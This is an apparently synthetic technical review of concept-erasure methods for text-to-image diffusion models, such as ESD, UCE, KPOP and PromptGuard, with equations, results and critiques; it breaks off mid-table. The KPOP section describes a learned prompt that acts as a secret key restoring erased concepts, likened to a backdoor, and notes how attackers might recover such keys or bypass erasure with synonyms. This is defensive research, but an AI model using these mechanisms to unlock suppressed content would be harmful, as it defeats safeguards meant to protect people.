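# Concept erasure in diffusion models guided by auxiliary prompts and preferences

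## How image models follow text, and what guiding erasure from outside means

Concept erasure means changing a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer generates a chosen target concept, such as nudity, a living painter's style or a particular celebrity's face. Many researchers call this unlearning. It is needed because developers train these models on images and captions scraped from the web in bulk, so the models learn to reproduce pornography, copyrighted styles and private photographs.

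A developer can instead filter the training data and retrain from scratch, as was done for version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, the open model family used in most erasure research. Retraining took 150,000 GPU-hours and did not fully work. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from the filtered version 2.0. Another option is a filter that checks finished images, but anyone who has downloaded the code and weights can switch it off. Erasure usually changes the weights themselves.

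### From noise to picture

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. In training, developers take a real image, mix random noise into it and train a neural network to predict the noise they added. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of what the network predicts, and repeats this until a picture remains. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this much cheaper by moving it out of pixel space. Their encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent, the noising and denoising happen there, and a decoder turns the clean latent back into pixels. Stable Diffusion follows this design. Its training loss is

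$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise predicted by the network with weights $\theta$. The squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $\epsilon$ and the prediction. Training lowers the average of this sum over many images, noise samples and steps. Most erasure methods reuse this expression but replace $\epsilon$ with a different target.

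The prompt reaches the network through a text encoder, usually the one from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to place an image and its caption close together in a shared space. The encoder turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, its embedding. These vectors then enter the denoising network, a U-Net, at its cross-attention layers:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

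The queries $Q$ come from the half-finished image, one for each location. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, one of each per token, and $d$ is the length of a key. Each location compares its query with every key, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The location then receives the weighted average of the values. With the prompt "a dog on a beach", the locations where a dog is forming put most of their weight on "dog". Three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, produce the queries, keys and values, and several erasure methods edit only $W_K$ and $W_V$.

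Cross-attention alone tends to follow the prompt too loosely, so image generators add classifier-free guidance. At every step the network makes two predictions, $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$ with the prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}\,]$$

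The bracketed term is roughly the direction that makes the image more like the prompt. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A typical value of $\alpha$ is 7.5.

### The standard recipe for erasing a concept

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the general form of erasure by fine-tuning. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and train a second copy until its noise prediction for the target concept matches the frozen copy's prediction for something harmless:

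$$\min_\theta \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{target}}) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_{\text{anchor}})\rVert_2^2$$

The frozen weights are $\theta^*$. The harmless replacement, which may be an empty prompt, is called the anchor concept, a term from *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023). The papers use the word "target" differently, with Kim and Qi using it for the replacement and Kumari and colleagues for the concept to remove.

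The best-known version is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from the 2023 paper by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues. It goes a step further than matching the empty prompt:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} \leftarrow \epsilon^*_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,[\,\epsilon^*_{\text{target}} - \epsilon^*_{\text{empty}}\,]$$

The stars mark the frozen copy's predictions. The bracket is the one from classifier-free guidance, with the target concept as the prompt and a minus sign in front. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which applies erasure to a newer family of generators called flow-matching models, writes the arrow as a loss, the squared difference between the two sides. ESD matches the empty prompt only when $\eta = 0$, though summaries often describe it that way without the condition. If predictions were single numbers, and the frozen copy predicted 0 for the empty prompt and 1 for "nudity", ESD at the usual setting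 of $\eta = 1$ would train the model to predict −1 for "nudity".

ESD needs no outside images, only the name of the concept and a thousand training steps. At each step, the model in training produces a partly denoised picture of the concept, the frozen copy makes its two predictions for that picture, and the weights move towards the combined result. Which weights are trained matters a good deal. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so the erasure depends on the prompt naming the concept, which suits an artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help to draw a car whether or not the word "car" appears in the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues therefore used ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in images whose prompts never mention it.

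ESD-u cut the 796 flagged images to 134. Raising the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity cases erased from 83% to 92%, but the drop in a classifier's accuracy on images of ordinary objects also grew, from 7% to 34%. Whole object classes were harder to erase. Averaged over ten classes, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2%, but recognition of the nine remaining classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing churches removed the crosses but mostly left the buildings, and 54.2% of the images were still recognisable as churches.

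Three other methods serve as baselines in much of the later work:

- **Concept Ablation (CA)**, by Kumari and colleagues, trains the model to treat a prompt with the target like the same prompt with a broader anchor, so that "Grumpy Cat" gives some ordinary cat.
- **Unified Concept Editing (UCE)**, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) presented in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, does no gradual training: it solves a least-squares equation for new $W_K$ and $W_V$ matrices that give the target the anchor's keys and values and leave a list of other concepts as they were.
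- **SPM**, from *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023), freezes the original weights and trains a very small add-on module.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a general add-on method. It freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. A LoRA file is small, and a developer can merge it into the model or remove it.

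All of these baselines have flaws. *All but One* (2023) criticizes ESD for tending to replace a target with something completely unrelated, and CA for also affecting neighbouring concepts. The baselines are also old by the standards of the field, though *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still compares against ESD, CA and UCE. According to *Empty SPACE* (2026), cross-attention remains a basic building block of many leading image models. The Flux models, however, combine text and image by other means. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps UCE as a baseline partly because its edit works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

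### Defining the target from outside

All of these baselines identify the target by a word or phrase. ESD, for example, defines "nudity" as whatever the original model predicts when given the prompt "nudity". In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) trace a security problem to this approach. Removing "nudity" may leave "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" intact, and nobody can list every prompt an attacker might try. They argue that a model edited through text behaves as if it did not understand the unsafe prompt, but still contains the visual concept.

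One response is to guide erasure with something other than the concept's name. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey covering work up to May 2025, groups methods whose objectives come from auxiliary prompts or preferences under the heading "Externally Guided or Explicit Intervention Optimization". It lists two such methods. KPOP, which Bui, Doan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts*, trains an auxiliary prompt, a learned set of vectors, to take over the target concept. Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), by Park and colleagues, trains on preference pairs, each an unsafe image and a safe counterpart.

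Xie and colleagues credit external guidance with "controllable, interpretable, and semantically precise concept erasure", but warn that its dependence on labelled data or preference modelling may make it hard to scale. They base this praise more on how the two methods work than on measured results. Their survey rates the effectiveness and utility of loss-based training, closed-form edits, adapters and adversarial training, but does not rate external guidance.

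These methods mostly change the model itself. KPOP fine-tunes the network's weights while it learns the prompt, and DUO trains a LoRA of rank 32. Guidance from outside means that the definition of the target comes from outside the model. This fits KPOP only loosely, because KPOP learns its prompt from the original model's own predictions, whereas DUO's image pairs add information that the word for the concept does not carry.

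The survey also applies the class more narrowly than it defines it. Xie and colleagues file the class under cross-attention methods, but Park and colleagues deliberately leave the cross-attention layers untrained. The survey puts PromptGuard, which appends a learned soft token to the user's prompt, among the text-encoder methods, and SafetyDPO, which trains on safe and unsafe image pairs, among the adapters. Both belong beside KPOP and DUO when methods are grouped by the source of their guidance. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) extends this kind of work to models that generate an image in only a few steps.

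Preference methods need a way to turn "this image rather than that one" into arithmetic, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each image $x$ a score, or reward, $r(x)$, and sets the probability that a judge prefers $x^+$ to $x^-$ at

$$p(x^+ \succ x^-) = \sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If the safe image scores 2 and the unsafe one 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that the safe image is chosen is about 0.73. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, since only the difference counts. Recorded choices can therefore show which of two images ranks higher and by how much, but not whether either is acceptable.

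### How researchers measure the result

An evaluation must test whether the target concept is gone and how well the model still generates everything else (preservation). The measures below are common in the literature.

| Measure | What it records | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure success rate (ESR), as in both surveys | Share of images for target prompts in which a classifier still finds the target | Lower |
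| ESR-k, as in Bui and colleagues | Share of such images in which the target is missing from the classifier's top k guesses | Higher |
| Nudity rate | Share of images in which a detector finds exposed body parts | Lower |
| Defence success rate (DSR) | Share of images made under attack in which a detector does not find the target | Higher |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | Statistical distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones | Lower |
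| CLIP score | Similarity between an image and a text in CLIP's shared space | Higher for other prompts, lower for the target |
| LPIPS | Perceived difference between the original and the edited model's image for the same prompt and starting noise | Lower for other prompts, higher for the target |

The measures in the first two rows share a name but run in opposite directions, so an ESR of 95% can mean near-total success or near-total failure. The detector's threshold can also change which method looks better. Bui and colleagues ran NudeNet, the usual nudity detector, on I2P images at several confidence levels. At a threshold of 0.3, ESD looked better than UCE, with 5.32% of images flagged against 6.87%. At 0.7, UCE looked better, with 0.68% flagged against 0.74% for ESD.

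A defence success rate also depends on what the detector looks for. For nudity, Park and colleagues count four NudeNet labels for exposed breasts, genitals and anus. For violence, they ask GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that can read images, whether the picture might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety. Many non-violent pictures would fit that description.

FID and CLIP score can miss changes in individual images. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase 50 artists at once, the CLIP score on everyday captions hardly moved (31.22, against 31.32 for the original model), and FID rose only from 14.49 to 15.10. But LPIPS rose from 0.05 with one artist erased to 0.22 with 50, which means the same prompt and noise now gave a visibly different picture. LPIPS does not measure whether that picture was worse. At 500 artists, all three measures showed the damage,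 with FID at 72.40. Small differences in FID deserve little weight. ESD's nudity erasure, for example, improved FID from 14.50 to 13.68, and Gandikota and colleagues suggest this may be because COCO, the photograph collection they compared against, contains no nudity. In the ESD tests, the CLIP score for the unedited model was 0.1592, on a different scale from the 31.32 in the UCE tests, so CLIP scores should be compared only within one paper.

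## Learned prompts that take over a concept during training

A diffusion model uses some of the same weights to draw garbage trucks and buses, so training it to stop drawing one tends to damage the other. Bui (2025), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, measured this by comparing CLIP scores before and after erasure. Erasing "garbage truck" hurt "bus", and erasing "nudity" hurt "women" and "men" more than "bamboo" or "notebooks". *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024), from the same group, reports that removing even one concept with earlier methods, including ESD, CA and UCE, can significantly weaken others.

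KPOP tries to limit this damage by training the network to stop responding to the target concept's name while learning an auxiliary prompt that can still generate the concept. The developer releases the edited network but not the prompt. The idea comes from prompt tuning, which adapts a frozen language model by training a few extra input vectors.

### The two losses

KPOP trains the network's weights $\theta$ on a sum of two terms. Leaving out the noisy latent and the time step, it is

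$$\min_\theta\; \underbrace{\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_{\text{target}}) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_{\text{anchor}})\rVert_2^2}_{\text{hiding}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_{\text{target}}, p) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_{\text{target}})\rVert_2^2}_{\text{recovery}}$$

The hiding loss is the standard erasure loss, with "a photo" or an empty prompt as the anchor. When the auxiliary prompt $p$ accompanies the text, the recovery loss instead trains the edited model to predict what the original model predicted for the target. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much recovery counts relative to hiding.

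The prompt has its own objective. In the 2025 formulation, which Bui gives, it is

$$p = \arg\min_{\lVert p - c_{\text{target}}\rVert_2 \le \rho}\; \lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_{\text{target}}, p) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_{\text{target}})\rVert_2^2$$

The method searches within a distance $\rho$ of the concept's embedding for the vectors that best restore the original output. The first version, in *Removing Undesirable Concepts in Text-to-Image Generative Models with Learnable Prompts* (Bui, Doan and colleagues, 2024), measured the distance from the previous round's prompt instead. That limit keeps each change small but lets the prompt drift far from the concept over many rounds.

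Training alternates between the two objectives. One round in the first version goes like this:

1. Hold the weights fixed and compute the recovery loss with the current prompt.
2. Move the prompt one gradient step in the direction that lowers this loss.
3. Hold the new prompt fixed and compute the hiding loss plus $\lambda$ times the recovery loss.
4. Move the weights one gradient step, and start again.

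Suppose again that predictions are single numbers, and that the original model predicts 0 for the anchor and 1 for "nudity". Partway through training, the edited model might predict 0.4 for "nudity" alone and 0.7 for "nudity" with the prompt. The prompt step raises the 0.7 to, say, 0.8 and leaves the 0.4 unchanged. In the weight step, the hiding loss is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the recovery loss is $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$. At the usual setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, recovery adds only 0.004 to the total, so the step mostly pushes the 0.4 towards 0. In the first round the weights are still the original ones, so the prompt has nothing to restore and becomes useful only after training has begun to erase the concept.

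The first version of Bui and colleagues' paper has a misprint that could confuse anyone implementing the method. Where they write out the weight update in full, the recovery term has the anchor as its target. Training on that formula would suppress the concept with and without the prompt, which contradicts the objective stated just above it and the recovery they later demonstrate.

The recovery loss helps preserve the model's ability to draw related objects such as buses. Many different sets of weights satisfy the hiding loss, including some that would leave the model unable to draw wheels or metal panels, and therefore buses. The recovery loss rules these out because the model must still draw a complete garbage truck when the learned prompt is present. The easiest remaining change is to break the link between the words and the picture while leaving the drawing ability in place. Bui and colleagues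 contrast KPOP with TIME, an earlier editing method that penalises every change to the weights equally. KPOP penalises changes in the output, so weights that hardly affect the output can move freely.

The argument has a gap, though, because neither loss includes other concepts, such as a bus. KPOP protects those concepts only to the extent that they depend on the same weights as the target. If the target is a garbage truck, anything the model doesn't need to generate one is unprotected.

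### Appending the prompt or adding it

The auxiliary prompt enters the network at the cross-attention layers, after the text encoder. Bui and colleagues tried two ways to insert it. Let $C$ be the encoded text, with $m_c$ vectors, and let the prompt $p$ have $m_p$ vectors of the same width. The image has $m_z$ locations, and $d$ is the length of a key, as before.

| | Concatenated | Added |
|---|---|---|
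| Input for keys and values | $C$ followed by $p$ | $C + p$ |
| Size of $K$ and of $V$ | $(m_c + m_p) \times d$ | $m_c \times d$ |
| Size of the attention weights | $m_z \times (m_c + m_p)$ | $m_z \times m_c$ |
| Size of the output | $m_z \times d$ | $m_z \times d$ |
| Possible prompt length | Any | Must equal $m_c$ |

The output has the same size whether the learned prompt is concatenated with the text's keys and values or added to them, so the rest of the network needs no change. Concatenation gives each image location extra vectors to attend to and leaves the text's keys and values intact. Addition shifts the text's vectors, which ties the prompt more closely to the text but doesn't allow a longer prompt.

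If the prompt is an exact copy of the text, concatenating the two leaves the output unchanged, because every key appears twice and each copy receives half the original attention weight. A copy of the target's embedding would therefore be useless as a recovery prompt in the edited model, since the output would stay suppressed. The search has to find a prompt that differs from the concept's name but makes the edited model generate the concept, as the name did before the edit.

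A longer prompt can store more, but the softmax weights at each location add up to one, so the prompt vectors and the text vectors must share them. Stable Diffusion pads every text to 77 tokens, and Bui and colleagues make the prompt $k$ times as long as the padded text. Suppose one vector scores 5 at some location and all the others score 0. With $k = 1$ there are 154 vectors, and the high-scoring one receives $e^5/(e^5 + 153)$, or 49% of the weight. It receives 15% with the default $k = 10$ and less than 1% with $k = 200$. Training can partly compensate by learning many useful vectors instead of one, but the weights still become flatter as the prompt grows. Bui and colleagues give this flattening as the reason longer prompts eventually stop helping.

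### Erasing objects

All the main experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 1,000 training steps on one example at a time. The object test uses Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes such as churches, parachutes and French horns. Bui and colleagues erased five classes at once, generated 500 images per class, and repeated this for four different choices of the five. A ResNet-50 classified the images. In the table below, erasure is the share of images for erased classes where the classifier's top prediction was a different class, and preservation is the share of images for the other five classes where its top prediction was correct.

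*Removing Undesirable Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Learnable Prompts* (2024), the revised KPOP paper, reports that KPOP preserved 75.3% when it was given the classes to preserve in advance, but only 26.6% when it was not. The first version reported the 75.3% without this distinction, along with 99.2% erased. That result was close to the original model's 78.0% and well above ESD's 41.2% and CA's 44.2%.

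The table also includes three later results that Bui reports on the same test. MACE combines LoRA modules with a direct edit of the attention matrices. Adversarial preservation (AP), from Bui's group, searches during training for the concept that erasure harms most and adds a loss term to preserve it. AGE, also from that group, replaces the neutral anchor with a concept closely related to the target.

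| Method | Erasure | Preservation, kept classes unknown | Preservation, kept classes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | 78.0% | n/a |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% | n/a |
| CA | 98.4% | 44.2% | n/a |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% | 62.1% |
| KPOP | 99.5% (99.2% if known) | 26.6% | 75.3% |
| MACE | 99.3% | 47.4% | n/a |
| AP | 98.6% | 55.2% | n/a |
| AGE | 98.1% | 73.6% | n/a |

Without a list of classes to keep, KPOP does worse than ESD and CA, the methods it was meant to improve on. The list nearly triples its score. KPOP's published loss has no term for such a list, so the starred runs must have used it in some way beyond the two losses, and that addition accounts for most of the preservation. The second route alone evidently does not protect unrelated classes in this test. AGE comes within two points of KPOP's best result in a table that reports UCE's score without the list. AGE's success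 also suggests that the choice of anchor matters a lot and that KPOP's neutral anchor is weak. Bui found that general anchors were only moderately good at both erasing and preserving, while closely related ones were good at both.

The revised paper's text does not match its table. Bui and colleagues still call 41.2% the lowest preservation among the baselines, although UCE's is now 23.4%. They also describe KPOP as 3.2 points better than the starred UCE on the classifier's top prediction and 1.7 points worse on its top five. Those differences are between the unstarred rows (26.6% against 23.4%, and 47.8% against 49.5%). Between the starred rows, KPOP leads by 13.2 points on the top prediction and by 2.0 on the top five. Even the larger lead is uncertain, because UCE's result varied with the choice of classes by a standard deviation of 34.6 points.

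### Erasing nudity and styles

To erase nudity, Bui and colleagues followed ESD-u and trained only the layers outside cross-attention. On the I2P prompts, at a NudeNet threshold of 0.3, the share of images with any exposed body part fell from 16.7% to 3.95% (about 785 images to about 186). KPOP had a lower rate than ESD, UCE and CA at every threshold they report, and its rate at 0.8 was 0.0%. It also had the fewest detections of the most sensitive body parts, though not of less sensitive ones such as feet.

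KPOP did comparatively little damage to ordinary images. Its FID on everyday captions was 16.73, between UCE's 15.98 and ESD's 17.14, while CA's was 20.76. The nudity result is the best evidence that KPOP erases concepts well, but the same group's later AP method did about as well. Bui reports a rate of 3.64% for AP at the 0.3 threshold, the same rates as KPOP at 0.5 and 0.7, and a better FID of 15.52.

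Artistic styles are harder to score because no reliable detector was available. Bui and colleagues erased the styles of artists such as Kelly McKernan and Thomas Kinkade, using only the artists' names in training. They generated 200 images per artist from long prompts written for that artist and measured CLIP score and LPIPS.

| Method | CLIP, erased artist (lower is better) | LPIPS, erased artist (higher is better) | CLIP, other artists (higher is better) | LPIPS, other artists (lower is better) |
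|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 23.56 | 0.72 | 29.63 | 0.49 |
| CA | 27.79 | 0.82 | 29.85 | 0.76 |
| UCE | 24.47 | 0.74 | 30.89 | 0.40 |
| KPOP | 21.24 | 0.79 | 29.57 | 0.51 |

KPOP has the lowest CLIP score for the erased artists, but also the lowest for the artists it was meant to preserve. The differences between methods for the preserved artists are much smaller than the standard deviations, which exceed three points, so it seems fair to call the scores "comparable", as Bui and colleagues do. UCE changed the preserved artists' images less than KPOP did.

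The CLIP score of 21.24 is less clearly a good result. To check whether CLIP could measure style, Bui and colleagues scored images from the original model against three texts: the full prompt, the artist's name alone and the content alone. For McKernan, the scores were 31.47, 27.67 and 29.69. For Kilian Eng, adding his name to the content lowered the score slightly, from 30.54 to 29.87. Adding the name raised the score by 3.5 points for Kinkade and 5.0 for Van Gogh, and for both of them the name alone scored higher than the content alone. Full prompts scored between about 30 and 35 on the original model's images, so a fall to 21.24 is larger than any of these differences. The edited images may therefore have lost some of the scene described in the prompt as well as the style, and that loss would count as better erasure under this metric.

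### How the settings trade erasure against preservation

Bui and colleagues tested different KPOP settings on one set of five erased classes: cassette players, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and French horns. Most of the preservation scores lie between 75% and 86%, and the revised paper repeats them unchanged. The scores almost certainly come from runs that used a list of classes to keep, so they may be weak evidence of how KPOP performs without one.

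Raising $\lambda$ weakens the erasure and helps preservation only slightly. The share of images in which the classifier's top five guesses left out the erased object fell from 96.8% at $\lambda = 0.01$ to 80.6% at $\lambda = 1$ and about 40% at $\lambda = 10$. Over the whole range, preservation, measured by the classifier's first guess, rose from 81.6% to around 86%. A high $\lambda$ keeps the weights close to those that could draw the object, so the object also appears without the prompt. Bui (2024) gives the same explanation in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

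The other settings are the type of prompt, its length $k$ and the layers that receive it. A U-Net has cross-attention layers in its downsampling path, one in the middle, and more in its upsampling path.

| Prompt | Layers | Erasure, first guess | Erasure, top five | Preservation, first guess | Nudity rate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | All | 96.40% | 92.32% | 84.48% | 1.7% as printed |
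| Concatenated, $k=1$ | Middle | 98.60% | 96.04% | 84.76% | 2.17% |
| Concatenated, $k=10$ | Middle | 98.84% | 95.48% | 81.68% | 1.70% |
| Concatenated, $k=100$ | Middle | 99.68% | 97.08% | 82.68% | 1.15% |
| Concatenated, $k=200$ | Middle | 99.60% | 96.80% | 77.24% | 1.49% |
| Concatenated, $k=10$ | Middle and up | 99.64% | 97.92% | 75.68% | n/a |
| Concatenated, $k=10$ | All | 99.65% | 98.36% | 59.04% | n/a |

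Bui and colleagues write that concatenation lowers the nudity rate by 0.3 points compared with addition, but their table shows the reverse, with 2.0% for concatenation and 1.7% for addition. The table probably swaps the two rates, because its concatenation row matches the $k = 10$ row exactly on every other measure, and the nudity rate is 1.70% in both the $k = 10$ row and the main nudity experiment.

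A larger problem is that this comparison changes both how the prompt is combined and which layers it reaches. The added prompt reaches every cross-attention layer, whereas the concatenated one enters only the middle layer. When both reach every layer, concatenation erases slightly more than addition (99.65% against 96.40%) but preserves much less (59.04% against 84.48%). On those figures, concatenation is the better choice only because it lets the developer confine the prompt to a single layer.

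Prompt length matters less than one might expect from the softmax argument. Erasure improves a little up to $k = 100$ and then levels off, and preservation drops clearly only at $k = 200$. Compared with the default of $k = 10$, a prompt with $k = 100$ erased more objects, left less nudity and scored one point higher on first-guess preservation. With one choice of classes and no error bars, a one-point difference means very little, but the 23-point loss from using every layer is probably real.

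### Looking inside the edited model

Xie and colleagues say that methods of this kind make erasure interpretable. For KPOP, the evidence is attention maps and similarity curves. The maps come from DAAM, a tool that uses cross-attention weights to draw a heatmap of where a given word influenced the image. The layers that Bui and colleagues examined have eight attention heads, which compute attention in parallel, so each word gets eight heatmaps.

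In the original model, most heatmaps for "cassette player" cover the player and most for "English springer" cover the dog, but those from the second head cover the background. After KPOP erased cassette players, the dog's heatmaps looked much the same, while those for "cassette player" spread across the picture. Bui and colleagues take this as a sign that the erasure works by diverting the model's attention away from the concept. The maps fit that account, but they would look similar after almost any successful erasure, because the image would contain no cassette player for them to cover. Two example prompts are also too few to show how regular the pattern is.

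The similarity curves are more informative. During training on "nudity", Bui and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the auxiliary prompt and several phrases, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The prompt resembled none of the phrases at first, then moved towards "nudity" and "a nude person" while staying unrelated to "a person" and "a face". Its closest match was "a nude person", rather than the training keyword itself. This version of KPOP did not require the prompt to stay near the keyword, so the resemblance is evidence of what the prompt learned. It would be weaker evidence in the 2025 formulation, where the distance limit $\rho$ guarantees some resemblance.

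Bui and colleagues also plotted the CLIP similarity between words and generated images during training. The similarity between "nudity" and images generated from "nudity" fell, while the similarity between "a person" and images generated from "a person" rose. ESD's curves were unstable. The similarity between "nudity" and images generated from "a person" also rose, which they interpret as the keyword becoming better at producing neutral pictures. But if the word's CLIP embedding stays fixed and the images come from the edited model, a rising score would instead mean that the pictures of people had moved closer to nudity.

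### From removing a concept to hiding it

In March 2024, Bui and colleagues presented KPOP as a way to remove concepts. Their introduction calls it desirable to "truly erase undesirable concepts from the models themselves", and they call the two stages of training "knowledge transfer" and "knowledge removal". They mention that the learned prompt can bring back erased concepts only near the end, among the ablations, where they call this an "intriguing property" of the method. They compare the prompt to "a hidden key that unlocks a backdoor in the model" and show recovered pictures of cassette players, trucks and churches, but give no success rate. They add that the public could not generate the concepts, because the developer would not release the prompt.

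By 2025, Bui and colleagues had made recovery the purpose of their method. They renamed the paper *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge* and presented it at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. They now argue that permanent removal is often impractical, since it can degrade the model and lose information for good. Their model instead suppresses a concept unless someone supplies a secret key, which is the auxiliary prompt. They want a key partly because regulations may change and a developer may want to give different users different levels of access.

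The main loss is the same in both versions, but the explanation of its second term changed. The term was first described as a way to spare other concepts, and is now described as what makes the key work. The results support the later explanation much better. Bui reports that with the key, the classifier's top prediction was the erased object in 71.5% of images, compared with 78.0% for the original model and 0.8% for the edited model without the key. The erased object was among the top five predictions in 95.3% of images with the key, compared with 97.6% for the original model.

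Those figures are for runs in which the method was given the classes to keep. In runs without that information, the key restored the object just as well, in 72.0% of images, but the classifier recognised the other five classes in only 26.6%. Someone with the key could therefore generate the five erased classes far more reliably than the five that the developer did not intend to change. This is expected, because the loss rewards the model only for keeping the target reachable.

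A developer who wants controlled access could also keep a copy of the original weights for approved users, who would then get the full 78.0%. KPOP's advantage is that a single edited network serves everyone and the secret key is a small set of vectors. The key is hard to keep secret if the edited weights are public, because the search that found it needs only those weights and the original model's predictions. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, anyone can download both, although anyone who has the original doesn't need a key. The key would matter more if a developer released a model only in edited form. An attacker would then have to search for a key without the original's predictions, perhaps by fitting a prompt to ordinary photographs of the concept.

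## Safety prompts added at generation time, and reference images as guides

KPOP's auxiliary prompt brings a concept back, so the developer keeps it private. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an auxiliary prompt of soft tokens to suppress unsafe content, and the image service adds it to the end of every user's prompt. The idea comes from chatbot system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation. Image models have no separate input for such instructions, so the tokens go into the same text input as the user's words.

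### Training the suffix

The text encoder looks up each token in a table with one row per token. PromptGuard adds a row and trains it while keeping the rest of the table, the encoder and the U-Net frozen.

The training data include 789 unsafe prompts. About 27% come from an earlier research collection, 25% from a web scraper for unsafe material, and 47% from GPT-4o mini. Each prompt has an unsafe image and a safe version of it. Yuan and colleagues made the safe versions with SDEdit, which adds noise to an image and then denoises it under a new prompt, largely preserving the layout. For sexual images, the new prompt was always "Fully dressed person, safe for work". For violent, political and disturbing images, GPT-4o rewrote the original prompt. The researchers checked the pairs by hand and added 200 harmless prompts that GPT-4o wrote about subjects such as animals, food and landscapes.

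On harmless prompts, the token learns from the ordinary denoising loss. On unsafe ones, the loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{unsafe}}, c) - \epsilon^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert_2^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{safe}}, c) - \epsilon^{\text{safe}}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $c$ is the encoded unsafe prompt with the token attached. The first term falls as predictions on the unsafe image get worse, and the second falls as predictions on the safe image get better. The paper prints plain differences, but minimising those would drive the predictions towards minus infinity, so the researchers presumably used squared errors.

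A higher $\lambda$ generally strengthens suppression, but not consistently. For sexual content, the share of unsafe images was 38.5% at $\lambda = 0.1$, 12.0% at 0.4, 30.5% at 0.5 and 3.5% at 0.7. At 0.7, the CLIP score on everyday captions was 23.84, compared with 26.52 for the unprotected model.

Yuan and colleagues train a separate token for each of four harms because they expect a single token to receive conflicting training signals. At generation time, they place all four tokens after the user's text. The table gives the share of images that a safety classifier flagged. The single-token figures come from a separate experiment.

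| Test prompts | No suffix | Token for that harm only | All four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 71.17% | 12.00% | 1.50% |
| Violent | 30.00% | 22.00% | 5.17% |
| Political | 36.17% | 12.50% | 12.17% |
| Disturbing | 19.50% | 11.00% | 4.50% |

The tokens evidently overlap in what they suppress. On violent prompts, the sexual token alone left fewer unsafe images (15.0%) than the violence token did. When Yuan and colleagues added self-harm as a fifth category, the four existing tokens already cut unsafe images from 44.5% to 14.5%. The new token alone cut them only to 23.5%, and all five together cut them to 10.3%. This overlap makes it easy to add harm categories but harder to tell what any one token does. The political category is also very broad, since the definition used to sort test prompts includes ballot boxes and protests alongside hateful symbols.

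### Safety, quality and speed

The main comparison uses Stable Diffusion 1.4. LlavaGuard, a model that reads images and text, is a second safety judge. SafeGen retrains the diffusion model's self-attention layers, POSI has a language model rewrite the prompt, and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers each denoising step away from a written description of unsafe content.

| Method | Unsafe, classifier | Unsafe, LlavaGuard | CLIP score, everyday captions | Seconds per image |
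|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.21% | 38.46% | 26.52 | 1.38 |
| UCE | 12.54% | 14.00% | 25.35 | 6.03 |
| SafeGen | 23.92% | 20.88% | 26.56 | 1.41 |
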